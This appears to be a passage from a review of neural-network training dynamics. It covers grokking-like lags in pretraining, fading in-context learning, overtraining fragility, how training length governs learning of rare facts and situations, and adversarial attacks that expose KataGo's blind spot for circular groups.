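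Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, argue that a version of grokking happens anyway. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. For each of four subject areas, including mathematics and code, they took 10,000 samples of training text and 10,000 test questions. They counted a training sample as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. They matched groups of training samples with similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the matching text had settled, and the delay was longer for harder material. They found no single moment when the whole model generalised.

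The study's design may make these jumps look sharper than they are. The researchers grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so accuracy in each group has to jump at that checkpoint even if the model's overall ability rises smoothly. They also focused on text that the model had learned early, which leaves the most room for a delay. A sample can also count as memorised before the model has trained on it, if its loss is already low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.

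Their measurements inside the model don't depend on how they sorted the questions. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, so each layer sends a token to only a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss on a piece of text had settled, the routes that different texts took through the model became more alike. This is further evidence that the model reorganises during a plateau, but it doesn't show whether the reorganisation caused the better answers.

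Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the earlier study because it tested the checkpoints only after extra training on instructions, which could have affected the results. They trained their own models, with 35, 60 and 130 million weights, and tested grammar directly with the BLiMP sentence pairs. From each sentence in a pair, they took the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical point, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They put the pair in a "seen" group if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and in an "unseen" group otherwise. The lag is the number of training steps between a model reaching 80% accuracy on the seen group and reaching it on the unseen group.

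The table gives the lags for three training runs of the model with 60 million weights, each from a different random start. A run counts as significant if random splits of the same sizes produced an equally long lag less than 5% of the time.

| Grammatical point | Lag in steps | Significant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 ("this sketch") | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
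| Subject and verb, set 1 ("Paula references") | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 ("the students perform") | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular verb forms ("the mushroom went bad") | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is soon to be" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

Five of the six sets show a lag, but BLiMP has 67 sets. The researchers left out 19 that the model learned almost at once and 27 on which it never reached 80%, among others. This is reasonable for a study of timing, but we can't say from these six how common the lag is.

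The split between seen and unseen phrases may also reflect how common their words are. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text tend to contain frequent words, and a model probably learns to handle frequent words sooner, whether or not it was trained on the exact phrase. Random splits don't control for this, so it would be better to match the two groups on word frequency. Another weakness is that a phrase counts as seen if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even if only after the model has passed 80%.

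Even if the lag is real, it occurs during the early rise. The models read only about 200 million tokens in total, and 900 steps covers about 90 million of them. Pythia-1B didn't plateau on subject–verb agreement until about 4 billion tokens. In Muckatira and colleagues' runs, the training loss was still falling smoothly and both groups were improving. They describe their result as an analogue of grokking but contrast it with the long gap in the classic experiments.

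Their measurements do show that a model's representation and its answers can develop at different speeds. They subtracted each incorrect sentence's representation from that of its correct partner and counted how many independent directions these differences covered. The differences spread over more directions after accuracy on unseen phrases passed 80%. For the second subject–verb set, the average difference still predicted poorly which sentence was correct, although the model usually preferred the correct one.

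Neither study shows an ordinary language model performing at chance for a long time and then suddenly gaining an ability. The features for repeated text that formed late in Pythia-6.9B are a better sign that something new can appear well into training.

### In-context learning that fades

An ability can also disappear while the training loss is still improving. A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Suppose the prompt gives the made-up word "dax" the label 1 and "blick" the label 0, then ends with "dax" for the model to label. The model can use the examples in the prompt to answer. If "dax" always had the label 1 in training, the model can also answer from memory, which researchers call in-weights learning.

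In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data that could be labeled correctly either by using the examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or by recalling labels stored in the weights (in-weights learning). In-context learning emerged first, then disappeared as in-weights learning took over. The training loss fell throughout, so it didn't reveal that the model was losing an ability. Only a test on which the two strategies give different answers could show the change, such as a prompt that gives "dax" the label 0 when its label in training was different. Singh and colleagues found the pattern in models of several sizes and on several datasets, and describe it as frequent but not universal.

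As in modular addition, two solutions fit the training data, and the one that appears first is later replaced. Here, though, memorised answers replace the flexible method rather than the other way round, so longer training doesn't always favour the more general solution.

The experiment's design limits what the result implies for large language models. Both strategies always worked on the training data, so the network could stop using one without doing worse on that data. In ordinary text, only the context gives the meaning of a new character's name or an invented term, so a model that stopped using context would predict such text badly. In-context learning should therefore fade most where memorised answers are enough.

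### Fragility after very long pretraining

A third kind of loss shows up only when someone modifies the finished model. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model by training it briefly on a narrower set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-1B. Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one at 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on standard exam-style questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one trained half as long. They call this catastrophic overtraining, although the drop is modest.

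A fine-tuned model's performance depends on how good the original model was and how much damage the fine-tuning did. Springer and colleagues found that this damage grows the longer the original model is trained. They trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise hurt longer-trained models more, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. As the original model trains, it at first improves faster than the damage grows, but eventually the damage grows faster and the fine-tuned model gets worse.

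They also derive this pattern for a simple linear network, which learns features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. In the idealised case, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by

change = (2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 7.5, and one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Every feature improves the network as long as nobody disturbs it. The weak features that it learns last bring so little benefit that the extra exposure to noise outweighs it.

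The effect isn't universal. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on the image task kept improving with longer pretraining, even as some other abilities got worse. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 30 million weights on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate separately for each checkpoint. Very long pretraining eventually hurt performance on two of the six tasks, and for four of them it hurt the fine-tuned model's ability to predict general web text.

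### Is training length or the learning rate responsible?

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so a later checkpoint has had both more training and a lower learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the lower learning rate is the main reason fine-tuning damages later checkpoints more. A lower rate lets a network settle into a sharper minimum, where a small change to the weights causes a large rise in the loss. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B both trained at a constant rate that was lowered only at the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat until the rate dropped, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning also rose sharply at that point.

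The timing is strong evidence against the idea that more tokens alone make a model fragile. It doesn't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from other changes, since developers often change the training data near the end too, and Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim to have proved causation. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones trained longer were still more fragile. However, a longer run with a gradually falling rate also spends more steps at low rates, so the two findings are compatible.

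Experiments that change the training method support the idea that sharpness plays a role. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models that kept a constant learning rate with the best of those that lowered it. With 8 billion weights, the constant-rate model scored 0.8 points lower before fine-tuning and 1.1 points higher afterwards. With 1 billion weights, it scored 1.7 points lower before and 0.3 points higher afterwards, though a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance.

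Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a group that includes several of Springer's co-authors and Springer himself, used an optimiser that looks for flatter minima. They estimate the damage from a change to the weights as

damage ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In a model with 60 million weights that had trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on general text by 0.5 with the standard optimiser and by 0.1 with theirs. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal loss before fine-tuning, so their optimiser wasn't simply slowing training down. Applying it for only the last 50 billion tokens to OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion, reduced the damage from fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

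The fine-tuning method also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that long pretraining harms OLMo-1B checkpoints less if the new data is introduced gradually or mixed with some of the original text.

Overtraining therefore doesn't erase concepts from the pretrained model, which keeps improving until someone modifies its weights. But it does make the concepts easier to damage, and a probe on the unmodified checkpoints could miss this. The learning rate's role is also relevant to AlphaZero, whose probe curves levelled off soon after its first learning-rate cut. If Rofin and colleagues are right, a cut can flatten a concept's curve and make the network more fragile at the same time. Researchers could test this by adding the same amount of noise to the weights of each AlphaZero checkpoint and probing them again.

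## How does training length decide which rare situations a network learns?

A network can keep learning progressively rarer cases while its average score stays level, because each case is too uncommon to move the average. How far it gets depends on how often each case appears in training, and therefore on training length. Simple arithmetic predicts the pace. Experiments on facts in language models support parts of this prediction, but also suggest that models may never learn the rarest facts.

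### The arithmetic of rare situations

Suppose a situation makes up a share p of all training examples. Each example misses it with probability 1 − p, so T independent examples all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−pT)

For a situation that occurs once in a million examples, this is 37% after a million examples and 0.005% after ten million.

One exposure is rarely enough, so suppose the network learns a situation after τ exposures. A situation that occurs with probability p in each example appears about pT times in T examples, so by then the network has learned every situation for which pT is at least τ.

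The number of such situations depends on how their frequencies fall off. In many kinds of data, a few things are very common and most are rare. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts the mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B and finds this pattern. A power law describes it. If we rank the situations from the most common to the rarest, the k-th has frequency

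p_k = C·k^−(1+α)

where α sets how fast the frequencies fall and C makes them add up to 1. Setting p_k·T equal to τ and solving for k gives the number of situations learned:

n = (CT/τ)^(1/(1+α))

The network still fails on every situation after the n-th. The chance that a new example shows one of these is the sum of their frequencies, which an integral approximates:

uncovered share ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ C·k^−(1+α) dk = (C/α)·n^−α

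Since n grows as T^(1/(1+α)), the uncovered share shrinks as T^(−α/(1+α)).

Take α = 1 and τ = 100. Then C is about 0.61, the number learned is √(0.61·T/100), and the uncovered share is 0.61/n.

| Training examples | Situations learned | Uncovered share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78 | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 247 | 0.25% |
| 100 million | 780 | 0.08% |

Coverage grows tenfold while average accuracy rises only from 99.2% to 99.92%, which would look flat on most charts. Each doubling of coverage takes four times as much training.

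AlphaZero's probe curves levelled off near step 128,000 of a million. If chess situations had the frequencies in this example and every position were drawn independently, the rest of the run would have nearly tripled the number of situations the network had learned. But self-play positions are not independent, because they depend on the network's own moves.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real data comes in clumps, as when many websites copy one news story. Suppose the once-in-a-million situation always appears in clumps of ten near-identical examples. Its frequency is unchanged, but a clump appears only once per ten million examples on average. The chance that the situation never appears is now 90% in a million examples and 37% in ten million.

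Lowering the threshold τ for all situations shifts the curve without changing its slope. With τ = 25, the network in the example learns twice as many situations at every training length. The threshold will also differ between situations, and the slope changes if rarer ones are harder to learn. If τ grows in proportion to k^β, the number of situations learned grows only as T^(1/(1+α+β)). With α and β both equal to 1, training 100 times longer then multiplies that number by 4.6 instead of 10.

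A network needs fewer exposures to a rare situation if it can apply what it learned from others. The network that learned modular addition is an extreme case, because its one general method worked on thousands of sums it had never seen. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found a milder effect in language models trained on 10 million and 100 million words, using a test grouped by how often each word occurs in the training text. Models trained on the smaller corpus learned words less well even when the words occurred equally often in both, so the other text in the larger corpus must have helped. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also handle new combinations of rare cases it has memorised.

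### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same arithmetic to training loss. It treats knowledge as discrete pieces, or quanta, which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a number sequence. In this theory, a smooth loss curve is an average over many sudden gains. The network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If each missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss whenever the network needs it, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to the uncovered share.

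"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes training a network on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or an even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, and it dropped earlier for the more common subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

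A subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the ten times the theory predicts. The network therefore needed about a third fewer exposures to learn the rarer subtask, so τ was not fixed even in a task built to fit the model.

The evidence from language models is weaker. As the Pythia models get larger, their loss falls with an exponent of 0.083. In this theory that exponent equals α, and such a small α means a very heavy tail. Even a model that had learned a million quanta would lack the one required for about 30% of its predictions. Training a hundred times longer would multiply the number of quanta learned by about 70 but cut that share by less than a third. On a linear time axis, the late part of such a curve would look like a plateau.

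To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model by the similarity of their gradients. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicts 1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. This means either that most predictions depend on several quanta or that learning isn't discrete. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

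The predicted exponent for training time is also unreliable. The theory predicts 0.077 for Pythia, but the measured values lie between 0.037 and 0.06. On the artificial task, the loss fell faster than predicted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates this exponent. It proposes the Domino model as an alternative, in which the loss falls as quickly with training steps as with model size. The claim that networks learn common situations before rare ones is therefore better supported than any forecast of how many more rare situations a network will learn in a longer run.

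### Why memorising a single example can pay off

With a threshold of 100, a situation that appears once in the training data contributes nothing. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) showed that the best possible learner would still use it. He considered classification tasks in which each class contains many subpopulations. For example, photographs labelled "bird" cover many species, viewpoints and backgrounds, and some combinations occur only once.

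A combination that occurs once in T examples may have a true frequency of about 1/T, in which case similar pictures will keep appearing and memorising the label helps with all of them. It may also be far rarer, which makes the memorised label almost useless. The learner can't distinguish these cases from one example. In long-tailed data, subpopulations with frequencies near 1/T make up a substantial share of the total, so the best strategy is to memorise every such example, including the useless ones.

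Feldman measures how far a learner has memorised the label of example i by

memorisation = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

If a network labels a picture correctly 95% of the time when the picture was in its training data and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the value is 0.85.

How much a learner's error rises if it doesn't memorise depends on how much of the data is in the tail. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where frequency is proportional to 1/rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. The frequencies in our example with α = 1 fall faster. A million examples would contain about 1,400 different situations, and half of these would occur exactly once, but together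 they would make up only 0.07% of the data.

The result sets a standard for learners but doesn't show that networks meet it. It also assumes that the label can't be predicted from the rest of the data, though transfer would often make this possible. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. Image classifiers usually make many passes over their data and can fit nearly every example, but a language model that reads a rare fact once, in a single pass, has much less chance to fit it.

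### How many exposures does a fact need?

Facts are a convenient test of the arithmetic because a model usually can't work them out from other facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

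People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong.

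They expected collecting more text to help little. BLOOM's accuracy rose roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents, so five times as much data of the same kind would add about 7. Text from different sources wouldn't help much either, because facts that are rare in one large collection tend to be rare in others.

Document counts overstate a model's exposure to a fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matched documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests this is one reason learning looks so slow in natural text. Its experiments added invented facts to the training data of models with 360 million weights, so the number of exposures was known. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

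Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled exposure more finely. They invented biographies for 20,000 people, divided the biographies evenly into groups that appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, and mixed them into web text. They trained a model with about 42 million weights on a billion tokens. It rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. A threshold of 100 is therefore realistic in size, but the change is gradual, and the right figure depends on the model and the test.

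They mainly tested whether a model learns as many facts when it is trained with less precise arithmetic, which takes less computation. They compared ordinary training, which multiplies 16-bit numbers, with a method that multiplies 4-bit numbers. On web text, the final losses differed by only 2%, but the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. At equal loss, it still needed 1.22 times as many. In the worked example, raising τ from 100 to 152 would reduce the number of situations learned after 100 million examples from 780 to 633. The uncovered share would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points.

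### Can forgetting put a fact out of reach?

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) concluded in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* that exposures don't add up if they are too far apart. The arithmetic so far assumes that they always do. Without that assumption, it no longer implies that a long enough run teaches a network everything in its data.

They continued the training of OLMo checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In the main experiments, a passage appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps. After each exposure, the log-probability that the model gave to the correct words jumped, and then it sank back. They measured the share of the gain that remained:

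retained share = (current value − value before the first exposure) / (peak value − value before the first exposure)

If the log-probability rises from −10 to a peak of −8 and later sinks to −9.5, the model has retained 25% of the gain. This share fell by about the same amount each time the elapsed training was multiplied by a given factor. Extending this trend to zero gives the point at which the model would have lost the whole gain. Chang and colleagues argue that if the next exposure comes later than that, the model will never learn the fact, no matter how long training lasts.

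A fact of frequency p appears on average once every 1/p examples. A longer run adds exposures but doesn't bring them closer together. If Chang and colleagues are right, longer training lets a network learn rarer facts only down to a certain frequency.

Chang and colleagues extrapolated this limit, and they caution that the real one may differ from their estimates and vary between kinds of facts. They describe forgetting as a power law, but under a true power law, what the model retains approaches zero without reaching it. Each exposure would then leave a small residue, and the residues could add up over a long run. The limit also depends on how the model trains. Cutting the number of passages per step from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated limit, measured in tokens, dozens of times shorter. A lower learning rate slowed forgetting of repeated passages, so cutting the learning rate may help a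 model keep rare facts even as it slows learning.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some support to counting exposures instead of measuring the gaps between them. It looks for a linear formula that turns the model's representation of a subject, such as a country, into that of the matching object, such as its capital. A good formula was very likely to exist once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough on average, and this held at both early and late checkpoints. Reaching the same count at a later checkpoint means the exposures were further apart, so gaps seem to have mattered little. But it may not be possible to infer much about the rarest facts in a relation from an average over the whole relation.

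Most other experiments can't separate the two explanations, because in a run of fixed length, a fact with more exposures also has shorter gaps between them. Researchers could tell them apart by keeping the gap constant and lengthening the run. Recall of a rare fact will eventually rise if exposures add up, but will stay near its starting level if Chang and colleagues are right.

Model size may also limit which rare situations a network learns. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a power-law relationship between a model's size and how often a fact must appear in the training data for the model to learn it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), wider networks learned rare tasks that narrower ones did not.

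### A plateau before any fact is recalled

Some of what a network needs for learning one fact is needed for learning all of them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies and tested them on new wordings, so remembering a sentence wasn't enough. The models first learned which birthplaces, employers and other details were common overall. Their performance then plateaued at the level of a model that knows nothing about any individual. They began to recall facts about particular people only after this plateau.

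The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. Since everyone appeared equally often, doubling the number of people halved the exposures to each person per step. The models therefore left the plateau after a roughly constant number of exposures per person, as we would expect if there were a threshold.

To study what happened during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a transformer uses at each point. They trained new models from scratch but gave them the attention patterns of a partly trained model. Except for patterns from the very earliest stage, those taken from later in the original model's training made the new model learn faster, and those from after the plateau eliminated the plateau. During the plateau, the original model had been learning to attend to a person's name when it had to state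 a fact about them. As in grokking, this plateau occurs while performance is still low.

A network can therefore learn part of what it needs for rare facts from common ones. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau became shorter because the model could learn the shared lookup method from the frequent names, but the model then took longer to learn the least frequent people. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training on a subset of people first and on everyone afterwards, especially when the population was large.

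Chang and colleagues found that an exposure to a fact raised its log-probability by about as much at 170 billion training tokens as at 1.5 trillion. This seems to conflict with transfer, but the model may have already finished the learning that helps with every fact. By 170 billion tokens, a model with 7 billion weights has probably long since learned how to look facts up, and only has to learn each separate fact.

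As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' models could recall facts about people in their training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never seen. A network may therefore give confident answers about a rare situation it hasn't encountered in training. When the researchers then trained a model only on new people, it lost much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced this loss but didn't prevent it.

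### New examples or more passes?

More passes over the same data can't show a network a situation that the data lacks. If a situation occurs once in a million examples on average, a set of a million examples has a 37% chance of not including it. That chance is still 37% after ten passes over the same set, but it would be 0.005% if the network saw ten million different examples instead.

For situations that are in the data, the comparison depends on what τ counts. If it counts every showing, including repeats, repetition does surprisingly well. In the worked example, 100 passes over a million examples would show the network each of the roughly 1,400 situations in them at least 100 times, so it would learn them all. The same amount of training on new examples would teach it only 780, because the exposures would be spread over more situations. A situation that occurs once in ten million examples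 would appear about ten times in 100 million new ones, which is too few to learn it. If it happened to be among the first million, repeating them would show it 100 times.

If τ counts different examples instead, more passes over the same data don't add to the count. Michaud and colleagues use this definition when they apply their model to repeated data. Which definition fits better probably depends on the situation. A birth date is the same in every example, so a network may be able to learn it from one repeated sentence. To recognise a tactical pattern in chess, a network has to see it in different positions.

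Chang and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. Showing the model the same passage ten times raised the log-probability of the fact more than showing it ten paraphrases, but the model forgot the fact faster. By the end of the experiment, the improvement was similar in both cases.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that a few passes over the same text lower average loss nearly as much as the same amount of new text, but that the benefit of further passes drops sharply. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) argues that the useful number of passes differs between datasets. It trained language models for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens and calculated how much new text would have given the same loss. The larger the dataset, the more new text the repeated passes could replace,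 up to a point.

Loss can be a poor guide to factual learning, however, because it can stay flat while a model forgets many facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a finished LLaMA model with about a billion weights for another 100 passes on documents about particular entities. The model's error in predicting the text fell and soon levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes, then collapsed and stayed low. In shorter runs on several models, entities that were rare in the original training data were hardly learned at all. The training changed only a small set of added weights in a model that had already finished pretraining, so a network that repeats its data from the start may behave differently.

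### How to test for rare situations

Grouping a test set by frequency would show progress that is hard to see in an average. The table does this for the worked example. The first three rows give the share of each group's situations that the network has learned, and the last row gives the network's accuracy on a random test set, assuming it fails on every situation it hasn't learned.

| Situations by rank | Share of encounters | 1 million examples | 10 million | 100 million |
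|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 94.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11–100 | 5.2% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 101–1,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 16% | 76% |
| Random test set | 100% | 99.2% | 99.75% | 99.92% |

Between 10 million and 100 million training examples, the score on the third group rises by 60 points, while the score on the random test set rises by less than 0.2. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale would also show its steady decline, but not which situations the network had learned.

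Ordinary sampling strongly favours common cases. In Lu and Zhang's invented biographies, nine groups contain equal numbers of people but appear in the training data at different frequencies. A test set that samples people at those frequencies takes half of its facts from the most frequent group and only about 3% from the four rarest combined. Lu and Zhang therefore tested the same number of people in every group.

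To apply such a test to a plateau, researchers would count how often each situation had occurred up to each checkpoint, as *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* does for countries. If exposures add up, each group's score should start to rise after about the same number of exposures, so the scores of rarer groups should rise later. If forgetting sets a limit, the scores of the rarest groups should never rise. If the network has stopped learning altogether, every group's score should stay flat, including those still below their maximum.

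Frequency alone can be a misleading measure of what a model has learned. Countries that the training text mentions more often also tend to be larger, so a model can often guess which of two countries is bigger without knowing the size of either. Counts can also be too coarse. *MemoReason* (2026) measured how much worse a model answered questions about a document when invented names replaced the real ones, and found no clear relationship between the drop in accuracy and the average frequency of the real names. Lu and Zhang assigned invented facts to frequency groups at random, which avoids the guessing problem and makes the exposure counts exact, but requires control over the training data from the start.

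## Can a network trained far past its plateau still miss a rare situation?

The exposure calculation assumes that each situation stays equally common throughout training. That is roughly true for a language model trained on a fixed collection of text, but AlphaZero generates its own training data. As its play improves, some positions become rarer or vanish from its games, so longer training may add almost no examples of them. Go programs trained in a similar way became much stronger than any human player, yet they misjudged one kind of position so badly that a person who knew about it could beat them.

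### When a longer run adds few exposures

If a situation's frequency changes during training, its exposures add up step by step:

exposures = B · (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_S)

where B is the number of positions per training step, p_s is the situation's frequency at step s, and S is the number of steps. If the frequency falls fast enough, this sum approaches a limit.

Suppose one in a million self-play positions contains a certain situation, and AlphaZero processes 4,096 positions per training step. At a constant frequency, the network would see the situation about 4,100 times in a million steps. If the frequency instead halves every 100,000 steps, the network would see it about 295 times in the first 100,000 steps and about 590 times in total, however long training lasts. In that case, a network that needs 1,000 exposures to learn the situation would never learn it.

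McGrath and colleagues describe the training loop in enough detail to see which parts of it widen coverage and which narrow it.

| Part of AlphaZero's training loop | Likely effect on coverage |
|---|---|
| Training uses only the latest million positions | Narrows it, because older kinds of position drop out |
| Each game supplies at most 30 positions on average | Widens it, because training draws on more games |
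| The program picks its first 30 half-moves partly at random | Widens it, mainly in the opening |
| The search starts from move probabilities with added noise | Widens it, mostly to positions close to normal play |
| In 80% of games, a player resigns when its expected score falls to 5% | Narrows it, because the rest of the game never happens |
| The other 20% of games continue to the end | Restores some of those positions |
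| The policy comes to prefer certain openings | Narrows it |

McGrath and colleagues describe the random moves and noise as ways to make the games more diverse. The other effects are inferences from how the loop works. AlphaZero's strong preference for one reply in the Ruy Lopez is an example of how its openings narrow.

The limit of a million positions matters most for rare situations. If a kind of position occurs once in ten million and the positions are independent, then about 90% of the time the network has no example of it to train on. Noise helps little if the situation arises only after dozens of unusual moves by both players. Resignation can also hide a mistake, because if the network wrongly evaluates a position as lost, the player resigns before the game's result can reveal the error.

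Self-play can correct such errors, since each player gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses. In idealised forms of self-play, the players provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But AlphaZero's two players use the same network, so they tend to share the same misjudgements and may leave them uncorrected.

### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Sometimes a group forms a large ring around some of the opponent's stones. The rules treat such a group like any other, and people have no special difficulty with it.

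In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, which played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves. It learned to capture large circular groups of stones that KataGo did not recognise as being in danger.

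The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 search trials per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million trials per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player, and a novice from the research team beats it convincingly in *Human games*, a set of published game records.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture. Another copy of KataGo on the winning side would probably have estimated its chances at below 1%. Under AlphaZero's resignation rule, that copy would have resigned a won game in 80% of cases.

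KataGo also kept its weakness through about the last three quarters of its training, even as it grew stronger. The attack that beat the final network worked well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through the run, but not against an earlier one.

Without any retraining, the attacker also beat two other superhuman programs in some games, winning 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to novices should win almost no games against programs this strong. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He could also win after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy against more programs, including FineArt and Sai. David Wu, who developed KataGo, told Scientific American that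 strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### What extra training repaired

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a circular group was already forming, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 search trials per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 trials per move, and it still won by capturing circular groups.

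In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they trained the attacker and KataGo alternately for nine rounds. When KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The other defence was a new Go program built on a transformer.

| Network | Attacker | Search trials per move | Games lost |
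|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

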